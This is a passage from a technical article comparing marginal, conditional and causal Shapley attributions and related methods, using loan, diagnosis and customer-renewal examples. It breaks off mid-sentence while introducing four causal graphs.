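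Janzing and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the dummy axiom, which Shapley values are supposed to satisfy, because the axiom holds for the game v. In the conditional game, x₂ is a useful player because knowing its value improves the guess, even if the model f doesn't use x₂.

Their general argument starts from a graph in which a hidden common cause makes three features vary together, and all three affect an output Y. Setting the first feature from outside breaks its tie with the other two but leaves them tied to each other. The expected output is then

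E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = ∫ E[Y | x₁, x₂, x₃] p(x₂, x₃) dx₂ dx₃,

where p(x₂, x₃) is the joint distribution of the other two features over everyone, not just over people with this value of X₁. That is the marginal expectation. The inputs of a program always behave like this when someone sets them by hand.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on smartphone measurements and on simulated Gaussian data with three and ten features. They calculated how far each kind of Shapley value was from the weight times the feature's distance from its average. The marginal values came closer, but for a linear model the marginal value equals that product, so the experiments could hardly have come out any other way. The argument therefore depends on the distinction between inputs and features, which is enough to support it for questions about the program.

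Many questions are about the program itself. A developer may ask whether a faulty import has filled the salary field with monthly figures and lowered the scores, or whether a new version of the model has stopped using a field. An auditor may ask whether the program uses an applicant's age. Answering these questions requires knowing what happens when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Conditional values would obscure the answer, because they can give credit to an unused field that is correlated with one the program uses.

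Some researchers still defend the conditional definition of Shapley values. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the marginal calculation as a biased estimate of the conditional values when features are dependent. *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021) reports an argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Both points can be true without settling which definition to use, because whether a number is biased depends on what it is meant to estimate.

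Both sides of the debate over marginal and conditional attributions also appeal to the effects of actions. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, illustrate the disagreement with a model that adds X1 and X3, where X2 causes X3 and the two are always equal. A marginal attribution gives X2 zero, which they call misleading, especially if someone uses it to recommend changes. They also say that conditional attributions can point people to features whose change would have no impact. In their example, the criticism of marginal attributions is right, because changing X2 changes X3 and therefore the model's output. If X3 caused X2 instead, the data would be the same, but the criticism of conditional attributions would be right.

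### What "interventional" refers to

Lundberg came to accept the causal justification. In *TreeSHAP is not exact*, a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub, he wrote that features are never independent in practice, but that one can break the dependence between them for causal reasons instead of assuming there is none. He pointed readers to the paper by Janzing and colleagues and said that SHAP used the interventional method by default. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) confirms this for SHAP's software for explaining tree models, provided the user supplies a reference data set.

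The notation, like the name, is ambiguous. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the marginal version as E[f(x) | do(S)]. Bucur (2025) uses almost the same expression, E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], for causal Shapley values. There, the do applies to the features themselves, and the unknown features respond. With the applicant's salary set to 75,000, the expected balance stays at 30,000 under the first reading but falls to 25,500 under the second. The second reading needs a causal graph, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) makes clear, while software can compute the first from the model and a table of data.

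### Redundant features and impossible people

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two versions a catch-22.

Conditional values depend on which features the analyst decides to include, even when the choice makes no difference to the model. Kumar and colleagues prove this by adding an exact copy of one feature. Suppose the bank's file lists monthly as well as annual salary. The new field contains no new information, and nobody's score changes. With three features in the game, the conditional values become

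- balance: ⅓ × (−31,000) + ⅔ × (−2,500) = −12,000
- each salary field: ⅓ × (−37,500) + ⅙ × (−9,000) = −14,000.

The two salary fields now have a combined attribution of −28,000, compared with −23,250 for salary alone, and the balance's attribution has shrunk from −16,750 to −12,000. The feature added first gets the credit for what the features have in common, and with two salary fields the balance comes first only a third of the time. Kumar and colleagues worry that when a sensitive feature has a perfect proxy, two fairness audits of the same model can report different amounts of influence for that feature, depending on whether they include the proxy.

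Marginal values avoid this but require the model to score people who could not exist. Kumar and colleagues describe a data set whose third feature is the product of the first two. To calculate the model's expected output when only the first two are known, the marginal version draws the third from its overall distribution, so it almost never equals their product. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them is more or less arbitrary, but the explanation still uses it.

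This does no harm in the loan example, because the bank applies the same linear formula to plausible and implausible applicants. It can do a lot of harm in a neural network or a large collection of decision trees. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against real people but not in the artificial cases that SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. An auditor who has reason to distrust a model's builder therefore can't rely on marginal values alone, even though auditing is one of their best uses.

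Kumar and colleagues also doubt that Shapley values can guide action even when a model has only one feature, and so no dependence between features. Suppose the model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² and the population has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1, whose output is 2, has a Shapley value of 2. That output is the model's maximum, so any change to x lowers it, even though the positive Shapley value and above-average x might suggest raising x further. This failure comes from the curve and the choice of baseline. Someone with a complete causal graph could still make this mistake if they relied on the attribution instead of calculating the new score.

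### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues, who include both creators of SHAP, propose choosing between marginal and conditional values by purpose, and do not regard the disagreement between them as a flaw in the method. They suggest marginal values, which are "true to the model", for questions about a particular program, and conditional values, which are "true to the data", when the model is only a tool for studying the process that produced the data.

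In the GitHub discussion, Lundberg explains why one attribution cannot both stay within the data and show which inputs the model uses. When two inputs are perfectly correlated and the model uses only one, finding out which one requires testing the model on cases where the two differ. The data contain no such cases, so an attribution that stays within the data has to split the credit between the inputs.

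Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference between marginal and conditional attributions with a US health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then computed attributions with body mass index as a fifth feature. Its marginal value was zero because the model doesn't use it, but its conditional value was nonzero because body mass index is correlated with features the model does use. They suggest that conditional values could help detect a model that still depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its builders removed, though they admit that a plain correlation analysis could also find the features that stand in for it.

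To test the second purpose, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal value. When the Lasso has kept the wrong member of a group, shared credit gives the right one another chance. (They got a similar benefit by switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, and using marginal values. That took seconds, where part of the conditional calculation had taken six hours.)

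Sharing credit among correlated genes is useful to a biologist choosing which genes to test in the laboratory, but it also gives credit to genes that have no effect and only vary with an active one. "True to the data" here means true to the correlations, so the biologist still has to run experiments to find out which genes have an effect.

For the first purpose, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time from the top. After each step they recorded the model's log odds of default, the scale on which a logistic regression is linear. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. They conclude that marginal values are more useful to applicants who want to know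 what they would have to change.

The experiment does not support that conclusion, because each step changed one feature and left the others fixed. It therefore tested which ranking is better for editing an application form. As Chen and colleagues explain, the marginal ranking is bound to do well on such a test in a linear model, since it puts the feature with the largest weight times distance first. It would also do better for the applicant with the 75,000 salary, where changing the balance, its first choice, gains 25,000 points, while changing only the salary, the conditional ranking's first choice, gains 15,000. If the savings equation holds, however, a real raise to the average salary gains 37,500 points, and the conditional ranking is the better guide.

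### Three graphs, one data set

Chen and colleagues note that the dispute disappears when the features are independent, and suggest as future work rewriting the model in terms of underlying independent factors. For the loan this is easy. Salary and U2 are independent, and substituting the savings equation into the bank's formula gives

score = 2.5·X1 + 5·U2 − 225,000.

The attribution for salary is now 2.5 × (−15,000) = −37,500, which is the effect of the raise, and the attribution for U2 is 5 × (−500) = −2,500.

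Unfortunately there is a second way to do it. Define R as X1 − 1.2·X2, the part of the salary that the balance does not predict. With Gaussian features, R and the balance are independent too, and

score = R + 6.2·X2 − 225,000.

Now the balance gets 6.2 × (−5,000) = −31,000 and R gets −9,000. These four numbers are the two rows of the earlier table. The first rewriting fits the case where salary drives the balance, and the second fits the case where the balance drives salary. The conditional Shapley value is the average of the two and doesn't describe either case.

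A balance that drives salary is not absurd. People with savings can turn down a bad offer, pay for a course or move to a city with better jobs. It is also possible that neither affects the other and that both depend on something else, such as years of work experience. The following three sets of equations describe these possibilities, each with its own independent Gaussian noise terms:

| Causal graph | Salary | Balance |
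|---|---|---|
| Salary → balance | X1 := U1 | X2 := 0.3·X1 + U2 |
| Balance → salary | X1 := 1.2·X2 + U1 | X2 := U2 |
| Common cause Z | X1 := 16,000·Z + U1 | X2 := 7,500·Z + U2 |

In the second graph, U1 has a mean of 54,000 and a standard deviation of 16,000, and U2 has the same mean and standard deviation as the balance. In the third graph, Z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise terms have means of 90,000 and 30,000 and standard deviations of 12,000 and about 6,600.

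All three graphs produce salaries with a mean of 90,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000, balances with a mean of 30,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000, and a correlation of 0.6. For two jointly Gaussian features, those five numbers fix the whole distribution, so the bank's records would look the same under all three graphs, however many applicants they covered. The bank's formula and the applicant's marginal and conditional Shapley values are also the same.

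The effects of acting are different:

| Causal graph | Points per dollar of salary | Points per dollar of balance | Raise needed for the loan | Deposit needed for the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary → balance | 2.5 | 5 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Balance → salary | 1 | 6.2 | 25,000 | about 4,030 |
| Common cause | 1 | 5 | 25,000 | 5,000 |

Any attribution method that uses only the model and the data is a function of the model f, the distribution P and the applicant's features x. These are identical in the three worlds, so the method must return the same answer in each. But the right answer for salary is 2.5 in the first world and 1 in the other two, so no such method can be right in all three. This applies to Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and any future method that uses only these inputs. A larger sample would not help, because the argument already assumes that P is known perfectly.

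The table also shows why each side can find examples in its favour. The marginal values, −15,000 and −25,000, are exactly right for the common-cause graph, where raising one feature to its average does not change the other. (Janzing and colleagues use this kind of graph to introduce their formula.) When the balance affects salary, the marginal values still rank the features correctly but understate the effect of raising the balance to its average, which would add 31,000 points. When salary affects the balance, only the conditional ranking is correct. The conditional values, −23,250 and −16,750, do not equal the effects in any of the three graphs.

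In a more complicated graph, salary affects the balance and a common cause affects both. The data then don't settle even the sign of a raise's effect on the score. Suppose people from wealthy families tend to have both higher salaries and larger balances, but any given person who earns more develops expensive habits and saves 30 cents less for each extra dollar. If family wealth had a strong enough influence, the records would again look exactly the same, but each dollar of a raise would change the score by 1 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.5 points. We can get any effect by choosing other values for the effect of salary on savings and adjusting the common cause to match. So the data don't even limit the effect unless we assume there are no hidden common causes. That assumption would still leave the first two graphs, and a choice between a raise of 10,000 and one of 25,000.

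The argument depends on the noise being Gaussian. If the equations are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, its shape can sometimes reveal which way an arrow points, though the usual methods for this also assume no hidden common cause.

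## Does an action that changes the prediction also change the outcome?

The applicant who is 25,000 points short can get the loan with a raise of 10,000 or with an extra 5,000 in the bank. Either change brings the score to zero, so the bank's program approves the loan in both cases. The bank might not consider them equivalent, because it wants to be repaid. An applicant who keeps a cousin's 5,000 in the account only until the day of the decision is no better able to pay the instalments.

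Whether a deposit helps the bank depends on why savings predict repayment. Write Y for the outcome, here the applicant's ability to repay, on the same scale as the score. (The equations for Y are an addition to the published example.) Perhaps the savings themselves protect the loan, because a borrower who loses a job can go on paying from the account:

Y := X1 + 5·X2 − 225,000 + noise.

Or perhaps the money makes no difference, but thrifty people both save more and repay more reliably. If U2, the part of the balance that does not come from salary, is purely a matter of thrift, the outcome might follow

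Y := 2.5·X1 + 5·U2 − 225,000 + noise.

Since U2 is X2 − 0.3·X1, the right-hand side again comes to X1 + 5·X2 − 225,000 plus noise. The bank's formula is therefore the best predictor in both cases, and past records of salaries, balances and repayments look the same in both. The actions have different results:

| Action | Change in score | Change in outcome if savings protect the loan | Change in outcome if the balance only reveals thrift |
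|---|---|---|---|
| Raise of 10,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Deposit of 5,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 0 |

Someone who knows the savings equation can calculate the total effect of any action on the score, but can't tell from the equation whether the deposit makes the loan safer.

### Three claims behind one piece of advice

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, take apart the assumption that an attribution shows people what to change. It contains three claims about a highlighted feature: a person can feasibly change it, changing it would change the model's output, and changing it would change the real outcome. They argue that popular attribution methods cannot reliably deliver features that meet these conditions. (The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published a later version in 2026 as *Explainable AI needs formalization*.)

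Whether an action must change the outcome as well as the prediction depends on its purpose. An applicant who only wants a loan needs the model to predict that they will repay, even if their actual chance of repaying stays the same. A doctor in intensive care who uses a mortality model to choose a medicine needs the medicine to lower the patient's actual risk of death, not just the predicted risk.

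Each claim can also fail while the others hold. An applicant can't become younger, even if the model uses age and age affects repayment. If the balance is only a sign of thrift, the deposit is feasible and raises the score but doesn't change the chance of repayment. An applicant who insures the loan against job loss becomes a safer borrower, but the score stays the same because the bank's program has no field for insurance.

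### Features that the outcome causes

Thrift separates the score from the outcome because it is a common cause of the balance and repayment. The two also separate when a feature is an effect of the outcome. This is normal in medicine, where doctors use symptoms and test results to detect the illness that produces them. Let X1 be exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the illness and X3 the patient's fever, with

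Y := X1 + U

X3 := Y + V

where X1, U and V are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone who knows X1 and X3 can subtract one from the other and get U + V. The two noise terms vary equally, so the best guess is that half of this sum is U. The best linear predictor of Y is therefore

X1 + 0.5·(X3 − X1) = 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X3.

| Feature | Weight in the model | Effect of one unit on the prediction | Effect of one unit on the outcome |
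|---|---|---|---|
| X1, exposure | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| X3, fever | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Exposure and fever have equal weights, but only reducing exposure makes the illness less severe. Reducing exposure by one unit lowers both severity and fever by 1, so the prediction falls by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A drug that reduces fever by one unit lowers the prediction by 0.5 but doesn't change the severity.

Without the fever reading, the best predictor would give exposure (X1) a weight of 1, which equals its effect on the outcome. Adding the fever reading halves the average squared error, from 1 to 0.5, but also halves the weight on exposure. A more accurate predictor can therefore be a worse guide to action, and testing its accuracy on new patients would not reveal the problem.

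### Gaming the model and improving the outcome

Algorithmic recourse means actions by which a person can turn an unfavourable model decision into a favourable one. The cousin's 5,000 meets that definition. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2023), in *Improvement-focused causal recourse*, object to such advice. They want recourse to recommend actions that improve the outcome, not ones that only game the predictor. For the patient, that means less exposure to the toxin, and for the applicant it means the raise, as well as the deposit if savings do protect the loan.

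A practical argument supports their position. When the patient's exposure falls by one unit, the prediction and the outcome both fall by 1, so the model stays accurate. If every patient took the fever drug, predictions would drop but the illness would not, and the hospital would have to retrain the model or stop using it. Similarly, if all of a bank's refused applicants learned to borrow from cousins for a week to raise their balances, balances would soon stop predicting repayment, and real savings would no longer count in an applicant's favor.

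However, the restriction serves the bank more directly than the applicant. Because the formula for Y contains noise, the bank refuses some people who would have repaid. They have nothing to improve and only need a different decision. It seems fair to tell them that a deposit would change the score, as long as nobody claims it would make them safer borrowers.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists know a version of this problem from ordinary regression. In many medical papers, the second table lists the coefficients from a single regression model, both for the treatment or exposure under study and for the variables the researchers adjusted for. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) uses causal diagrams to show how readers go wrong when they interpret all these coefficients as the same kind of effect.

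Suppose savings help people repay the loan, and the bank regresses past repayments on salary and balance. With enough data, the coefficients are 1 for salary and 5 for balance. The balance coefficient is the total effect of a dollar of balance on the outcome. The salary coefficient is only the direct effect of a dollar of salary, because the regression compares people with equal balances. The total effect of a dollar of salary is 2.5.

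To estimate the effect of salary, the bank has to leave the balance out of the regression, which gives 2.5. To estimate the effect of the balance, it has to keep salary in, because people with large balances also tend to earn more. Without salary, it would get 6.2 rather than 5. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single regression applies the same adjustments to every variable in it, although the variables have different causal roles. According to *Reflection on modern methods*, a different exposure generally needs a different model.

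All this assumes no hidden confounding. If the balance is only a sign of thrift, the coefficients are still 1 and 5, but the balance has no effect on repayment, and the direct effect of salary is 2.5. The salary coefficient of 1 then comes from comparing people with the same balance and is not an effect of any kind. If one of them earns 10,000 more than another, the savings equation would normally add 3,000 to that person's balance, so that person must be less thrifty by 3,000. The extra salary raises ability to repay by 25,000 points and the lower thrift reduces it by 15,000, which leaves a difference of 10,000.

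For a linear model, a chart of marginal Shapley values shows the same table of coefficients, with each one multiplied by the person's distance from the feature's average. Readers can misread the chart in the same way, and they are probably more tempted to compare bars on a common scale than coefficients in a column.

### Suppressors

The balance in the thrift case is a collider, a variable affected by two others, here salary and thrift. Salary and thrift are independent overall, but related among people with the same balance, because a high earner with an ordinary balance must have spent a lot. The resulting collider bias can give a large weight to a feature that has no connection with the outcome.

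Haufe and colleagues give a minimal example. Let X2 and the outcome Y be independent, and let

X1 = Y − X2.

If X1 equals Y − X2, then X1 + X2 equals Y exactly, and the best linear model gives each feature a weight of 1. X2 is useless for predicting Y on its own, but adding it to X1 cancels the part of X1 that is unrelated to Y. A feature that helps in this way is called a suppressor. In a more realistic case, a disease is associated with high blood pressure but not with age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a good model subtracts the baseline, which gives age a weight.

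Raising X2 by one unit in the world lowers X1 by one unit, so neither the model's output nor the outcome changes. Yet X2 still receives a nonzero attribution. For example, if Y and X2 both have mean 0 and variance 1, a person with X1 = −1 and X2 = 1 has the average outcome of 0, but the marginal Shapley value of X2 is 1 and the conditional value is ¼. Haufe and colleagues cite proofs that gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations can also highlight suppressors.

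The usual test of an attribution is to remove the features with high scores and check how much worse the model predicts. This test does not detect the problem. An attribution that ranks X2 highly passes, because the best prediction from X1 alone explains only half of the variance in Y.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, have an example that shows how such a score might mislead a patient. A doctor measures blood glucose to find out whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), but the patient has eaten breakfast against instructions. The reading is

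G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and U is noise with standard deviation 10. In this population 15 per cent have diabetes, and breakfast has no influence on who does. The probability of diabetes given both measurements is approximately

σ(0.4·(G − 0.4·C − 109)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. With a reading of 120, a patient who ate 20 units of carbohydrate has about a three in four chance of having diabetes. For a patient with the same reading who ate 60 units, the chance is about 1 in 200, because the breakfast explains the reading.

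The Shapley values that Martin and Haufe computed therefore show a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This inference is sound, and a doctor who ignored the breakfast would diagnose less accurately, but it would be absurd to treat it as advice to eat more. Eating an extra 40 units of carbohydrate raises the reading by 16, the formula subtracts the same 16, and the predicted probability doesn't change. In this example, the negative attribution for C is therefore wrong as an estimate of how eating more would affect either the model output or the outcome.

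### cc-Shapley values

Martin and Haufe trace the error to the glucose reading, which is a collider between breakfast and diabetes. Their remedy, the causal context Shapley value or cc-Shapley value, keeps the familiar average over sets of features but treats the two roles in each comparison differently. It observes the feature under study and sets the others, the context, by intervention. For a feature j and a context S, the quantity to average is

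E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The cc-Shapley value of breakfast (C) has two terms, and both are zero. Without any context, C gives no information about diabetes (Y). With the reading (G) as the context, G is set from outside, which cuts it off from both breakfast and diabetes, so C still gives no information about Y. When G is evaluated with C as the context, knowing the breakfast still improves the diagnosis, but the credit now goes to the reading. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature with no open path to the outcome in the causal graph gets zero, whatever the context.

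It might seem simpler to look at each feature alone, which also avoids collider bias. That would miss features that matter only in combination. Toss two fair coins, give each the value −1 or 1, and let the outcome be their product. Neither coin alone says anything about the product, but the two together determine it. (Martin and Haufe use the values 0 and 1, for which the argument fails, since a coin that shows 1 raises the expected product from ¼ to ½.)

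Because the method treats the feature and its context differently, the values no longer add up to the prediction. The method also requires a causal graph and, in its basic form, two fitted models for every feature in every context.

A cc-Shapley value is still not the effect of an action, because it only observes the feature under study. The glucose reading gets a positive value, and forcing the reading down would not cure anybody. For a patient whose exposure and fever are both 1, in the earlier example, the cc-Shapley value of exposure is 1, which matches its effect on the outcome, but fever gets ⅓ and has no effect. Martin and Haufe compare their method with do-Shapley, a variant that sets the feature under study by intervention as well. It gives zero to both breakfast and glucose, since neither causes diabetes. They count this against do-Shapley, because the reading is plainly informative.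 For a patient who wants to avoid diabetes, though, two zeros are the right answer. (Causal Shapley values, which explain the model output instead of the outcome, again came out negative for large breakfasts.)

Martin and Haufe tested their method in three settings. They generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features and examined how one feature's coefficient changed when they took a second feature into account. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient substantially, while setting it by intervention left the coefficient unchanged. The theory guarantees this result. The experiment also showed that a graph estimated from the data by the DirectLiNGAM algorithm was good enough, although the simulated data met the algorithm's requirements of linearity and non-Gaussian noise.

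In another simulation, a higher body mass index raised both the risk of diabetes and two measures of blood sugar. The risk was 12 per cent at an index of 25 and 27 per cent at an index of 35. Ordinary Shapley values made a high index look protective because, among patients with equal blood sugar, the heavier ones were less likely to have diabetes. Their weight accounted for some of their blood sugar. The cc-Shapley values correctly showed that a high index raises the risk.

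The real data came from a study of signalling proteins in cells, for which biologists have a causal graph. Martin and Haufe predicted the level of the protein PKA from the levels of seven others. One of these, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA when considered alone. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive relation. This result is suggestive at most, because no one knows the correct attributions for these proteins. Agreement with the one-feature analysis can't prove the cc-Shapley values right, since that analysis is sometimes insufficient. The comparison also depends on a causal model fitted to the data, because Martin and Haufe computed the values on cases drawn from that model.

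### A subscription business

In the SHAP documentation, Dillon and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a company that wants to keep its subscribers. They wrote the equations themselves, so they knew the true effect of every feature. They trained XGBoost, a tree-based model, to predict who would renew, then compared the SHAP values with the true effects. The model used eight features, but these did not include two important variables: how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer has run into.

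| Feature | SHAP values show | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | Negative | Small, positive | Sales staff give discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Advertising spend | Positive | None | Usage and recent upgrades drive both spending and renewal |
| Sales calls | Too small an effect | Positive | Interactions with the customer take part of the credit |
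| Economy | Positive | Positive | No appreciable difference |

SHAP ranked discount, advertising and bug reports as the three most important features, but all three attributions mislead anyone who wants to raise renewals. The attribution for the state of the economy was correct because the economy is independent of everything else in the simulation, but it is also the only feature in the table that no company can change.

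The model relied on advertising because that one feature summarises both usage and upgrades, and the algorithm is biased toward simple models. Dillon and colleagues consider this error more dangerous than the one about bugs because a company could easily spend more on advertising and find out only later that it had achieved nothing, whereas nobody would add bugs to please customers.

They correct this with double machine learning, which estimates the effect of one chosen feature. One model predicts advertising spend from the possible confounders, and another predicts renewal from them. A final model then tests whether the variation in spending that the confounders don't explain is correlated with the unexplained variation in renewal. This test finds no evidence that advertising spend affects renewal (p = 0.85), which is correct.

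The same method fails for discounts. It estimates a large negative effect because the data don't include the real confounder, the customer's need for the product. Dillon and colleagues say that only some form of randomisation would help, unless the company finds a way to measure that need.

The effect of sales calls is another example of the Table 2 fallacy. In the simulation's equations, before the final conversion into a probability, each call contributes 0.005 directly, 0.015 through the interaction it creates, and 0.018 by making the customer feel a greater need for the product. Double machine learning would omit the 0.015 from the estimated effect if interactions were included as a control. To avoid this, the analyst has to know that interactions come after the calls and leave them out of the controls.

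When the causal order is unclear, Dillon and colleagues recommend controlling for the doubtful feature, because leaving it out tends to produce false effects, while controlling for it tends to hide real ones. This makes sense for a company that would waste money acting on a false effect, but less clearly for a refused loan applicant, who may wait for a larger raise than the loan requires.

### Declaring the actions first

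Double machine learning makes the analyst name the feature whose effect is in question. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, build the same discipline into an attribution. To compute their Causal Attribution Score, the user has to declare a set of actions, each with a baseline level and a target level. For a person with features x, the value of a set S of actions is

v(S) = E[ Y when the actions in S are at target and the rest at baseline | X = x ].

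The Shapley formula then divides the joint effect of all the actions among the individual actions, in units of the outcome. Finally, the score converts each contribution into a share by dividing its absolute size by the sum of all the absolute sizes, and a signed version keeps the direction.

In the loan example, suppose the declared actions are a raise of 10,000 and a deposit of 5,000. If savings protect the loan, each action adds 25,000 and gets a score of ½. If the balance is only a sign of thrift, the raise gets 1 and the deposit gets 0. We cannot tell from the bank's records which case holds, and Georgiades and Varnava do not claim otherwise. Their score assumes that the effects of the actions are identifiable, which normally requires no hidden confounders.

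The shares also omit the size and sign of the effects. Two actions that each add one point would get the same scores of ½ as two that each add 25,000, and an action that does harm looks like one that helps. Georgiades and Varnava themselves say that anyone choosing an action should keep the raw signed effects.

In a simulation with three actions and known effects, the paper's score had a mean absolute error of 0.107, compared with 0.173 for a simpler method that estimates each action's effect separately and then calculates shares. The advantage grew when the actions interacted strongly and vanished when they didn't interact. This is expected because, without interactions, both methods estimate the same quantity.

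With real data, they instead explained which characteristics make a treatment work better for some people than for others. One data set came from an experiment in Pennsylvania that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependent ranked 13th among the features that predicted the length of unemployment, but second among those that explained differences in the effect of the bonus. So a feature's importance for prediction can be a poor guide to its importance for deciding whom to offer a bonus, and neither ranking measures what would happen if someone acquired a dependent. The estimates behind the second ranking are also unstable. For the typical person whose case they explain, the estimated effect of the bonus on log unemployment duration was −0.075 in the main run, while five reruns averaged −0.155 with a standard deviation of 0.120.

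### In defence of explaining the prediction

Defenders of ordinary attributions can accept all these examples. The fever reading does raise the predicted severity by 0.5 per unit, and a bug report does raise the predicted chance of renewal. A SHAP value describes the prediction, so it is no less correct when someone wanted to know about the outcome. Georgiades and Varnava also treat predictive and causal attributions as answers to different questions.

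The predictive answer is still useful. Dillon and colleagues recommend SHAP for explaining what a model is doing and for diagnosing problems. In their example, a finance department that needs a revenue forecast and plans no changes can use the renewal model as it is, even though some of the signs look wrong. The odd result about discounts was also useful because it led the analysts to ask the business side, who explained how sales staff decide which customers get one.

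Images are a harder case for this defence. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs. In the training images, a watermark appeared mostly on dogs for the first group, equally often on both animals for the second, and never for the third. At test time, five attribution methods highlighted the watermark strongly in all three groups, even though it had helped predict the animal only in the first group's training images. The highlighting may still be accurate, because networks that had never seen a watermark classified slightly worse when one appeared. But a developer cannot use it to tell whether a network has learned to rely on the watermark.

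Haufe and colleagues raise a related difficulty for audits. A high attribution for a protected characteristic such as age may not mean that the model bases its decisions on age. If age is a suppressor, the model may only be using it to remove age's influence from another feature. Suppose X2 in their example is age. Changing the age field alone changes the output by one point per unit, so the marginal attribution correctly describes how the output responds to that field. But the output equals Y, which is independent of age, so older and younger people get the same scores on average. An auditor who wants to know whether older people get lower scores should therefore compare the scores themselves.

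## What do attribution methods compute when they are given the graph?

An attribution method that uses only the model and the data cannot account for the savings that come with a raise. Since 2019, several groups have therefore designed methods that also take a causal graph as input. In the loan example, if the savings equation is right, raising the salary to the average would add 37,500 points and raising the balance to the average would add 25,000.

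Those two effects add up to 62,500, so an attribution that divides the shortfall of 40,000 can't include both in full, however accurate its graph is. The excess of 22,500 is the effect of the low salary on the score through savings. Either a raise or a deposit would recover these points. The methods differ mainly in how they allocate them.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues, in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the Shapley formula but change the value function to

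v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

This is the expected score after someone sets the features in S to the applicant's values and the other features respond. Setting the salary to 75,000 lowers the expected balance to 25,500, just as in the conditional version. But setting the balance to 25,000 leaves the expected salary at 90,000, whereas the conditional version lowered it to 84,000.

| Order of inclusion | Nothing set | First feature set | Both set | Credit to salary | Credit to balance |
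|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, then balance | 15,000 | −22,500 | −25,000 | −37,500 | −2,500 |
| Balance, then salary | 15,000 | −10,000 | −25,000 | −15,000 | −25,000 |
| Causal Shapley value | | | | −26,250 | −13,750 |

Salary now ranks above the balance. This reverses the marginal ranking and agrees with the effects of the two actions.

Heskes and colleagues also split each feature's credit into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the expected score when the feature is set to its known value and the features still unknown keep their old distribution. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution changes in response. If salary enters first, its direct part is −15,000 and its indirect part is −22,500. If it enters second, its direct part is the same but its indirect part is zero, because the balance is already fixed. Averaging over the two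 orders gives −15,000 direct and −11,250 indirect.

Salary's value of −26,250 is therefore the average of its total contribution (−37,500) and its direct contribution (−15,000). It is not the effect of any action open to the applicant. A raise to the average salary would add 26,250 points for someone who saves 15 per cent of their salary, but this applicant saves 30 per cent.

The average of the direct and total contributions can even have the wrong sign. In the earlier model X1 − 3·X2, raising X1 by 10 to its mean lowers the score by 5. The direct contribution of X1 is −10 and its total contribution is +5, so its causal Shapley value, the average of the two, is −2.5. This negative value seems to imply that raising X1 would increase the score, even though the calculation used the correct graph.

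In the loan example, the causal Shapley values, −26,250 and −13,750, at least differ by the right amount, 12,500, which is also the difference between the effects of setting each feature alone. They match because, with only two features, the Shapley formula makes the difference between their values equal to v({1}) − v({2}).

With three features, attributions can even rank the features in the wrong order. Let A cause B so that the two are always equal, let C be independent of both, and let the model be B + 0.7·C. For someone who is one unit above average on all three, A and B each get an attribution of ½ and C gets 0.7. Yet returning A to its average would lower the output by 1, while returning C to its average would lower it by 0.7.

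A cause also loses credit when the graph includes more of the steps between it and the score. Suppose the bank's file has an extra field for the amount saved out of salary, 0.3·X1, which the model ignores. Salary now gets the 22,500 points that run through savings only if it enters before both the new field and the balance, which happens in a third of the orders. Its attribution shrinks from −26,250 to −22,500, although a raise has the same effect as before. In a linear model, a feature with no causes gets credit for only 1/(k + 1) of the effect it has along a path through k other features. In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021) object that causal Shapley values can give a feature less importance simply because the graph includes what lies downstream of it.

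### Four graphs behind the same data

To show what the graph adds, Heskes and colleagues compare four causal stories that produce the same data. They use a model that ignores X1 and predicts β·x₂, where both features have an average of zero and the expected X2 given x₁ is α·x₁. The stories are:

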